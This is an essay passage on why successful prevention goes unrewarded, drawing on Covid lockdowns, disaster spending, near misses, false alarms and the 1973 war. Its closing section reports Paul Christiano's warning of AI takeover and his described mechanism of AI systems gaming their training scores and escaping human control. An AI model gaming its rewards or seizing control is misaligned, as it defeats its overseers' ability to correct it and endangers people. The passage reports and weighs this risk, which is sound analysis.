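Even Sweden, the obvious choice for a comparison country without countermeasures, had many of them. The government banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved teaching for older pupils and students online, and stopped visits to care homes. It left primary schools, shops and restaurants open and relied on advice for most other things. Swedes travelled less, and many worked from home.

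Some forecasts for Sweden were far too high. In April 2020, researchers including several at Uppsala University adapted the Imperial approach and projected about 96,000 Swedish deaths by July under the country's existing policy. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people died. This error counts against the forecast because Sweden kept roughly to that policy, whereas the condition behind Report 9's projection of half a million deaths was not met. The model had underestimated how much people would change their behaviour voluntarily.

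The verdict then depends on the comparison. By the end of June 2020 Sweden's death rate was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, which suggests that stricter and earlier rules would have saved several thousand people. But Sweden's rate was lower than Britain's, and over the three years to 2022 Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, whatever the recorded cause. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, uses the European comparison in UnHerd (2025) to argue that lockdowns achieved little.

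Denmark and Norway are the better match for Sweden in climate, wealth and living arrangements, though more infected travellers may have reached Stockholm before anyone was looking for them. Their advantage over Sweden in deaths narrowed later, partly because deaths they had postponed occurred in 2022. Sweden's official commission concluded that year that relying mainly on advice had been fundamentally correct, but that the government should have done more, sooner, in February and March 2020. Sweden's experience shows that a rich country with a trusting population could stop a first wave without ordering people to stay at home, but the wave might not have stopped if Swedes had ignored the advice.

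### Would a week have saved 23,000 people?

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on how the government made its decisions. Its chair, Hallett, summarised them as "too little, too late". *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* cites evidence suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

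Paton objects that a 48% reduction in deaths is not credible when the review he considers best puts the entire effect of lockdowns at just over 3%. He describes the Inquiry's scenario as "one extra week of lockdown", which misses why timing matters. If infections double every 3.7 to 4.2 days, they grow between 3.2 and 3.7 times in a week. If equally effective measures begin a week sooner, the outbreak is less than a third of the size when they start, and deaths should fall by about 70%, which is well above the 48% estimate.

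The report's executive summary stated that modelling "has established" the effect of an earlier mandatory lockdown. Britain's statistics regulator looked into this claim in early 2026. Ferguson, whose evidence was the source of the 48%, confirmed that the model had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, when the government asked people to avoid pubs, offices and unnecessary contact. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* warned that the summary could mislead people about what the 23,000 referred to, and that "established" overstated how certain it was. The regulator did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions.

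The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that the word was "too definitive". However, he maintains in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the point about voluntary measures changes nothing, since the finding on timing rested on all the evidence. His argument is a fair defence of acting earlier, but it does little to justify the sentence in the summary, because a figure for the combined effect of advice and law does not show what the law would have added. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

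The scenario also assumes that people would have responded the same way a week earlier. Britain had reported only about five deaths by 9 March. Much of the caution that followed came from watching the numbers rise, and ministers would have had much less evidence to justify asking people to give up their normal lives.

Simon Wood, the statistician who led the paper on Britain's response, has argued since 2020 that infections were already falling before the lockdown began. Wood and colleagues note that daily deaths had peaked by 10 April, several days before policymakers expected. That was 18 days after the lockdown was announced, and deaths from COVID-19 typically came about three weeks after infection. This delay varied too much between patients for the peak in deaths to date the peak in infections to within a few days, but Wood may well be right.

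If he is right, the lockdown was not needed to make infections start falling, but it could still have saved many lives by making them fall faster. Suppose that each patient infects an average of 0.9 others under voluntary measures. Every 100 new infections then lead to 900 more before the outbreak dies out (90, then 81, and so on). If a lockdown lowers the average to 0.6, they lead to only 150 more. Both epidemics shrink from the first day, but the first causes six times as many further infections. Nobody has measured what the British average would have been without the legal order, so the order could have saved hundreds of lives or tens of thousands.

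Hallett's own account is compatible with Wood's view. She said that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. At the least, there would have been time to find out whether the restrictions were working. The government replaced them with a lockdown after seven days, when most of the people infected that week who would die of the disease were still alive.

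## Do voters and governments undervalue prevention that works?

Voters decide whether to keep the governments that set spending on prevention. Researchers can study how voters respond in the United States because federal disaster spending varies by county and from one election to the next.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as paying farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, and tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that a county that always votes Republican would not be mistaken for one rewarding a Republican president.

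Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more relief over a four-year term would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, though the margin of error allows for a reward of up to about a seventh of that from a similar increase in relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

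### What a dollar of preparedness buys

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevents. A county that had received 1% more of it over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction would save about $49 million. Spending 1% more on preparedness would have cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. This raised the estimate to about $15 saved per dollar spent.

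People often quote the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The statistical error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The calculation also applies the 0.105% to all the damage in the country, although most counties received no preparedness money in most cycles, and a 1% increase has no effect where spending is zero. That probably makes $15 too high. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the figure is an average over past projects, and the next project may be less urgent than the last. But even at a third of their estimate, or $5 for each dollar spent, prevention would be well worth the money.

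They concluded that voters were interested only in the cure, but one of their own results suggests that voters may be responding to direct payments. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid this way.

### Voters who say they want prevention

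*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after interest in COVID-19 had faded. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

Each person then rated four imaginary governors running for re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and another had declined to. The other two had faced the same choice about relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

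Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention on general-election ballots, and voters approved nine. That is 82%, compared with 75% for legislative referendums in general, but with only 11 measures the difference is less than one measure. Some of the votes also followed a disaster. California's flood bonds, for example, won 64% in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

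The simplest explanation for both sets of findings is that voters value prevention but seldom learn who provided it. Survey respondents knew what each governor had done, but a county's voters may never hear about a new drainage scheme. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters remain unaware of it.

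The survey also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is judging whether a disaster is coming and whether spending will prevent it. It defined prevention as when government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes both. Almost anyone would vote for prevention described that way, but in the disputes over Y2K and swine flu, people disagreed about both assumptions.

### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

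A voter who cannot check whether a levee is necessary has to consider the motives of whoever proposes it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. The voters in the model are fully rational and know that they are getting less prevention than they need. They still re-elect their politicians at very high rates, and they would punish a politician who spent more on prevention.

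A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Of 100 politicians, 80 are honest and 20 want to steer contracts to their friends. The honest ones propose a big flood-defence programme only when it is necessary, which is one term in five, so 16 of them propose one. The other 20 propose one whether or not it is necessary. A voter who hears such a proposal should raise the chance that its sponsor is dishonest from 20% to 20 in 36, or 56%. Honest politicians who expect this reaction will keep quiet even when the programme is necessary, which makes the remaining proposals even more likely to come from dishonest politicians.

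Healy and Malhotra's results can't settle whether voters are short-sighted or suspicious. Their estimate of how preparedness spending affects votes is slightly negative, but too uncertain to show that voters punish it. If politicians expect voters to punish such spending, few will risk it, and election results will contain little evidence of the punishment.

One experiment offers some evidence that suspicion of leaders reduces support for prevention. In *Who Do You Trust?*, players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. Only the leader knew what prevention would cost, and could exaggerate it. In some versions, leaders profited when citizens overpaid. Citizens noticed, trusted those leaders less and contributed less, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* However, the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed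 did not find corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention, though they were judging prevention in general rather than a particular politician's request for money.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If voters don't notice prevention, politicians should advertise it. If voters distrust it, advertising by the politician who wants the money won't help much, but an independent engineer's report might. Short, one of the three survey researchers, has told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). The first condition is the difficult one because voters usually can't tell whether the spending is wasteful.

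### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Voters and officials also learn from disasters that nearly happened, but often draw the wrong lesson. Psychologists define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. For example, a hurricane might weaken just before it reaches a city, or a tree might stop a mudslide short of a house.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments with members of the public and with professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. In the first, people chose how much flood insurance to buy, after some learned that they had earlier escaped a flood by chance. In the second, people decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Those who had escaped harm by chance bought less insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate,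 although they had information that the risk was high. The professionals made the same mistake, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

How people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost did. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared three groups facing the same hurricane: one knew nothing about earlier storms, one had heard about a near miss that did no harm, and one had heard about a near miss that did some visible damage. The group that had heard about the harmless near miss was the least likely to take precautions. Its members had become more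 optimistic but no fonder of risk.

These experiments used imaginary hurricanes, and real ones have not always had the same effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, that unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter described in Dillon's *Close encounters*.

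After a near miss, "it held" and "it almost failed" can both be fair descriptions, because the event is evidence about both how strong a defence is and how often it will be tested. Suppose a town does not know whether its levee is strong, with a 5% chance of failing in a severe flood, or weak, with a 30% chance. It also does not know whether severe floods come once in 20 years or once in 100. In each case, it considers the two possibilities equally likely. Then a severe flood comes and the levee holds.

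After the levee holds against a flood, the chance that it is weak falls from 50% to 42%, but the chance that severe floods are frequent rises from 50% to 83%. Multiplying the two risks, the town should raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a disastrous flood from about 1 in 190 to about 1 in 150. Residents who consider only the levee will conclude that the danger has fallen. With other numbers they could be right, for example if the town had good records of past floods but had never tested its levee.

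### Judging the decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decider knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the surgeon's thinking as better if the patient lived than if the patient died, although the information available beforehand was the same. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that the result should not affect their ratings.

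Successful prevention often gets little credit, even though nobody gets hurt. Another of Baron and Hershey's findings helps to explain why. When students judged gambles, they rated a choice more highly if the option the gambler had turned down would have ended badly. After a successful precaution, nobody can see how the rejected option would have turned out, and people who assume that nothing would have happened without the precaution will mark the decision down.

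### Quiet years behind the levee

In the levee effect, protection changes the danger itself by increasing what there is to lose. A levee keeps a floodplain dry, so people build on it. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys far more than it could have before they built there. The American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this pattern in the 1940s.

In an invented example, 100 houses stand on land that floods on average once every ten years, and each flood destroys them all. The average loss is ten houses a year. A levee that reduces floods to one every 100 years cuts that loss to one house a year. If the town then grows to 1,500 houses behind the levee, the average loss rises to 15 a year, more than before the levee, and a single flood destroys all 1,500. There is a 74% chance that the first 30 years will pass without a flood, so a generation can grow up there and reasonably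 say that the place never floods, while the eventual loss grows every year.

The levee can still be worth building, since each household is ten times safer than the original 100 were and 1,500 families have somewhere to live. But it needs a plan for the day it fails, such as limits on building, raised houses or compulsory insurance, and years without a flood make every part of that plan less popular.

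Sometimes the growth is planned. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved better levees. The planning researcher Raymond Burby found that 79% of the benefits claimed for the project came from new building that the levees would make possible. Hurricane Katrina later flooded much of what people had built. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15 per dollar leaves out this kind of loss, because they measured damage over a few election cycles and levees can encourage building for decades.

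### Crying wolf about tornadoes

People may also stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. Tornadoes are a good test of this cry-wolf effect because taking shelter cannot prevent a tornado, so forecasters can count their false alarms.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings end without a tornado in the area warned. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 onwards and found that storms of similar strength killed and injured more people in regions where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved false, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

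Casualty figures do not show what people did when they were warned of a tornado. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. The odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for every ten-point rise in the local false-alarm ratio.

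But people did not know what share of their local warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. Their impressions also did not predict whether they took shelter. It is hard to see how people could tire of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Perhaps they learn from experience without keeping count. The result may also be a coincidence. Everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio and the study covered only 17 events, so a few unusual counties could produce the pattern.

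A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find a cry-wolf effect. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

False alarms may weaken the response to tornado warnings, but the evidence is too mixed to say by how much. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, the most important outcome, but regions with many false alarms may have storms that are harder to forecast and more dangerous for other reasons. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

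False alarms are costly even if people keep heeding them. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values that time at $2.7 billion a year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

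Forecasters can make that trade because they know which warnings were false. The hospital staff in the earlier example could not, because most of the alerts that looked false had saved someone. When people respond to a warning by removing the danger, the warning can look false afterward, and they can lose patience with warnings that worked. Software defenders also complain of alarm fatigue, and some of the alarms that tire them may have prompted a repair in time.

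### Too little before a disaster, too much after one

People are most likely to invest too little in prevention when its benefits are shared, come after the next election and concern a danger that has not struck recently. Flood control fits this description well. So did fixing two-digit years in software in the 1980s, when the managers who would have paid for the repairs did not expect to still be in their jobs in 2000.

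Governments are more likely to buy too much prevention when the last disaster is fresh, the precaution is easy to see and a particular official would take the blame for leaving it out. Quiggin's account of managers who were safe only if they checked everything is an example. Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as another, though they did not compare its costs with its benefits. The economic model of Galanis and colleagues (2026) assumes that people treat a recent disaster as stronger evidence of future danger than it is. People may also accept an inflated price. *Preferences for Prevention*, an experiment that the Society for Risk Analysis presented in 2023, found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. This assumption can be wrong, since a cheap smoke alarm can reduce the damage from a house fire.

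A government can spend too little on one kind of prevention and too much on another, as the United States did before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. In the three years before the 2004 election, federal spending on preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell to $0.53 per person, from $1.59 four years earlier. Over the same period, grants to fire departments, mostly connected with terrorism, rose from $0.16 to about $3 per person.

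Public attention then returned to floods, but only briefly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the second figure counted only first choices and engineers had repaired many of the levees by then.

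## Can a warning that was heeded ever be proved right?

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to win back the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, told the cabinet on 24 April that the chance of Egypt opening fire in May was very small (Shalom, 2024). Egypt knew that its forces were weaker, and Israeli generals assumed that it would not start a war until it could bomb targets deep inside Israel. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared for war anyway. The army called up some of its reserves, but Egypt did not attack in May.

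The quiet made Zeira look right and the preparations look like a waste. On 6 October Egypt and Syria launched a joint surprise attack on Israel. According to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019), Elazar had put the regular army on high alert the day before and reinforced the front line, but the government did not mobilise the reserves, who made up most of the army, until the morning of the attack.

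The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* partly blames the earlier false alarms. Israel had mobilised a few times for nothing, and Egyptian President Anwar Sadat had called more than one year the "year of decision". It also quotes a different explanation from Mordechai Gazit, a senior official under Prime Minister Golda Meir, who thought Dayan and Elazar held back because they trusted the standing army completely. If Gazit is right, more dramatic events in May might have changed little in October.

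### What Egypt intended in May

Many people in Israel and the West believe that the mobilisation deterred an attack. If so, Elazar was right in May, and his success made it harder to persuade anyone in October. Gelber (2013), in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, disputes nearly every part of this account. From the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings and from Egyptian memoirs, he concludes that Egypt was not about to attack in the spring and that Israel's leaders did not think it was. He also argues that the army called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

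In his account, the Israelis were alarmed instead by the Libyan and Iraqi warplanes that reached Egypt in April. These gave Egypt the means to strike inside Israel, which removed the main reason for expecting it to wait. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. The date was almost exactly right, but the army ignored the warning when the time came.

Sadat gave two incompatible accounts. In an interview after the war, he said he had planned to attack in May but postponed it because of a summit between the American and Soviet leaders. In his memoirs, he said he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* dates the start of Egypt's deception plan to October 1972, which fits the memoirs. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an Israeli army investigation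 also found that Egypt and Syria had given Israel false information about how much they feared Israel, which is a different deception from staging preparations for an attack.

Sadat does not credit the Israeli mobilisation in either of his accounts. If he had backed down, though, he would have had good reason not to admit it, and Egypt has opened little of its military archive. The evidence so far leans against the view that Israel prevented a war in May, but does not rule it out.

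The political scientist Michael Handel called this kind of case a self-negating prophecy. A country mobilises because it expects an attack, the enemy sees this and postpones or cancels its attack, and even afterwards it is very hard to know whether the mobilisation was necessary. This is Merton's self-defeating prophecy, with the complication that the enemy can still attack later. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), Handel argued that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise, so armies should plan on having no warning at all.

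Military history is a poor guide to how often warnings work, because historians may never have heard of an attack that a general called off after seeing the other side mobilise. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise*, writes that surprise succeeded every time anyone attempted it in the 20th century, but those cases may leave out attacks that warnings prevented. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, complains that researchers have concentrated on failures and still have no agreed definition of a successful warning. She proposes judging warnings by whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the message reached the right people and whether those people were receptive. Documents can answer the last two questions even if nothing happened, but people still argue about the first in the case of May 1973.

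### Prophets who hope to be wrong

The philosopher Hans Jonas faced the same difficulty when thinking about technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that when an action might endanger humanity, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. He wrote that people make a prophecy of doom to stop it from coming true, so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards for being wrong, when their warnings might be why things had not turned out so badly.

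Jonas is right that the absence of a disaster does not justify mocking those who warned of it. But his defence applies equally to people who warned of something that was never coming, so it doesn't help anyone decide who deserves credit.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy started from a different puzzle, why people often know a catastrophe is likely but do not believe it enough to act. He thinks this is because they treat the disaster as only one of many possible futures. In 2002 he proposed "enlightened doomsaying", in which people think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and let that move them to prevent it. Dupuy likes to retell a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning and tells his neighbours he is grieving for them because they will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark,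 so that the prophecy will become false.

If the flood is certain to drown everyone, there is no point in building an ark, and if the ark works, the future was not fixed. Dupuy answers that the future people imagine must still include a small possibility of the disaster, because an accident could cause it. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which frightens both sides partly because a war could start by mistake.

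Enlightened doomsaying may motivate people well, but it is a bad way to find out whether they are in danger, because anyone who has resolved to treat a catastrophe as certain has stopped weighing the evidence. It can also do harm. A country that believes a false warning mobilises money and forces for nothing and may lose credibility abroad, as Small Wars Journal points out.

### The charge that nothing could refute the warning

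A sceptic can object that no event could show the warner was wrong if a disaster confirms the warning and the absence of one confirms that prevention worked. An astrologer could defend a failed horoscope in the same way. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory compatible with every possible observation was not scientific.

The objection is correct about people who treat calm as proof of the danger. Disaster and calm cannot both be evidence that the danger was real. In the earlier example, the danger has a 50% chance of being real, and if it is, good prevention leaves a 10% risk of disaster. There is therefore a 5% chance of disaster, which would raise belief in the danger to 100%, and a 95% chance of calm, which would lower it to about 47%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results average to the original 50%. Someone who would believe more strongly in the danger after either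 outcome should have held that stronger belief from the start. An honest warner has to concede that calm counts slightly against the warning.

But most warnings imply more than the final outcome. In August 2006 British police arrested a group of men suspected of planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives hidden in soft-drink bottles. No bomb went off, but the police had videos in which some of the men explained why they were about to die, as well as evidence of bomb-making chemicals. The first jury could not agree on whether the men had meant to attack aircraft, but in 2009 a second jury convicted three of them of plotting to do so.

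A warning that people heeded can therefore be proved right, in this case to the standard of a criminal court. The jury had evidence of what the men intended and what they could do, so it didn't need to see what would have happened if the police had not acted. The search could also have counted against the warning, since police might have found nothing in the flats. Egyptian files could provide similar evidence about May 1973. An order to attack, followed by a cancellation that mentioned the Israeli mobilisation, would vindicate Elazar. A complete set of files with no such order would largely vindicate Zeira.

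### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

A probability is harder to prove right. Forecasters often measure their accuracy by squared error. They take 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the probability they gave, and square the difference. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, while a sceptic gives it 0% either way. These are the possible scores.

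| What happens | Forecaster's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| People act, no disaster | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0 |
| People act, disaster | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 1 |
| Nobody acts, no disaster | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0 |
| Nobody acts, disaster | 0.40² = 0.16 | 1 |

When people act and nothing happens, the sceptic wins by 0.0025, but we learn almost nothing from this. Even if both of the forecaster's numbers are right, the sceptic will win 95% of the time when people act, because no disaster will happen in 95% of those cases. People would have to heed 14 such warnings before there was a better than even chance of seeing at least one disaster. Over many heeded warnings, the forecaster would average 0.0475, slightly better than the sceptic's 0.05.

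When nobody acts, the contest is much more informative. If the forecaster is right, the forecaster's average score is 0.24 and the sceptic's is 0.60. The gap of 0.36 is 144 times the gap when people act.

The 60% forecast for a world without action also goes unscored once people act. A forecaster who had said 99% or 6% instead would have got the same score of 0.0025. Scoring therefore cannot discourage forecasters from exaggerating the number that persuaded people to act. The same is true of Report 9's forecast for an uncontrolled epidemic. The sceptic's 0% for a world without action goes untested too, so sceptics can be reckless with that number without hurting their score.

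The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a way around this in 2011. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being picked, and gives extra weight to scores from the rarely picked options. If a lottery selects "do nothing" once in 100 cases, those cases count 100 times as much. Forecasters then have a reason to be honest about both numbers. Clinical trials use a similar lottery to decide who gets the treatment, but a government can't leave its border undefended after one in every hundred warnings just to get honest forecasts.

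### What a warner can write down beforehand

When people heed a warning, its estimate of the harm goes untested. The warner can partly make up for this by also making claims that can be tested. The first is how the harm would come about, in enough detail for others to check each step. The chemistry by which CFCs destroy ozone passed such tests years before anyone measured an ozone hole.

Intermediate signs can be much more informative than the outcome if the two sides disagree about whether the signs will appear. Suppose a sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Someone who starts out 50% sure the danger is real should move to 80% if the sign appears and to 20% if it doesn't. By comparison, calm after good prevention moved the same person only from 50% to 47%. Gartner's forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999 was useful because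 it gave people something to check before the deadline.

The warner should also say in advance which places or systems will go unprotected and predict what will happen to them. After Italy got through the Y2K rollover unharmed, defenders of the repairs could point to several kinds of protection it had enjoyed, but nobody had measured any of them beforehand.

The last commitment is a date, without which a warning can never be proved wrong. Dates are hard to get right because an enemy practising deception has every reason to make the days before an attack confusing, and it can postpone the attack. This is a problem for the widely held idea, described by Grabo in *Strategic Warning*, that evidence of an attack will keep improving as the hour approaches, so that analysts can give their firmest warning in the last few days or hours. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses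 Pearl Harbor and the October war to argue that planners who wait for an unambiguous warning may never get one. A reasonable compromise is to give a probability for a period, such as 30% by the end of next year. If the period passes quietly, the warner can extend it, but should also admit to being less sure.

Sceptics should also say in advance what evidence would count against their view. Their claim that there was never a danger is just as hard to refute if they can dismiss every disaster in an unprotected place as a special case.

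### Four false alarms out of 88

Few people who issue warnings have made commitments like these, so researchers have had to sort the true alarms from the false ones afterwards. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental scares that somebody had called needless. They judged only four to be false alarms.

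A case counted only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The four cases that qualified were the 1976 swine flu programme, American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The disease did return, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

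| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The low count of false alarms depends heavily on how undecided cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner require strong evidence before calling an alarm false, so they count none of the 32 undecided cases as false alarms. If all of those cases were harmless, there were 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. Among only the cases classed as real or false, four out of 32 were false, or one in eight.

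Prevention can also keep a case undecided, because once a ban stops people from eating a substance, it is harder to find out how it would have affected them. Saccharin and food irradiation could still be identified as false alarms because, as Hansen and Tickner note, scientists have tested them about as thoroughly as any hazard. A false alarm that attracted less research would probably still be listed as undecided.

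The other condition leaves out alarms that frightened the public but not the regulators. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, yet for a time fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. By ordinary standards that was a harmful false alarm, but it is not among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but it means the figure is not a count of all false alarms.

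In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) argued that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The study's list of real risks gives his complaint some support, since it includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators classify as generally safe.

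The choice of cases could bias the result either way. Most came from a handful of works, several by critics of regulation, who had every reason to look for embarrassing examples but may have chosen them badly. Needless rules that nobody complained about are missing. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they still conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that many favourite examples of needless regulation are poor ones. It doesn't establish how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

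### Christiano's warning and a quiet 2029

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He had helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier, he had joined the board of the foundation that oversees the AI company OpenAI.

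Christiano's warning has more checkable detail than most. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an individual trying to stop the US military. The warning has a date and is conditional. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down.

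Christiano also describes a mechanism in which developers reward AI systems for high scores rather than for doing what people want, and the systems learn to game the scoring. Meanwhile, AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, so systems could become much more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have said something very close to this in 2016. That counts in Christiano's favour, because it means he did not invent the mechanism to fit recent events.

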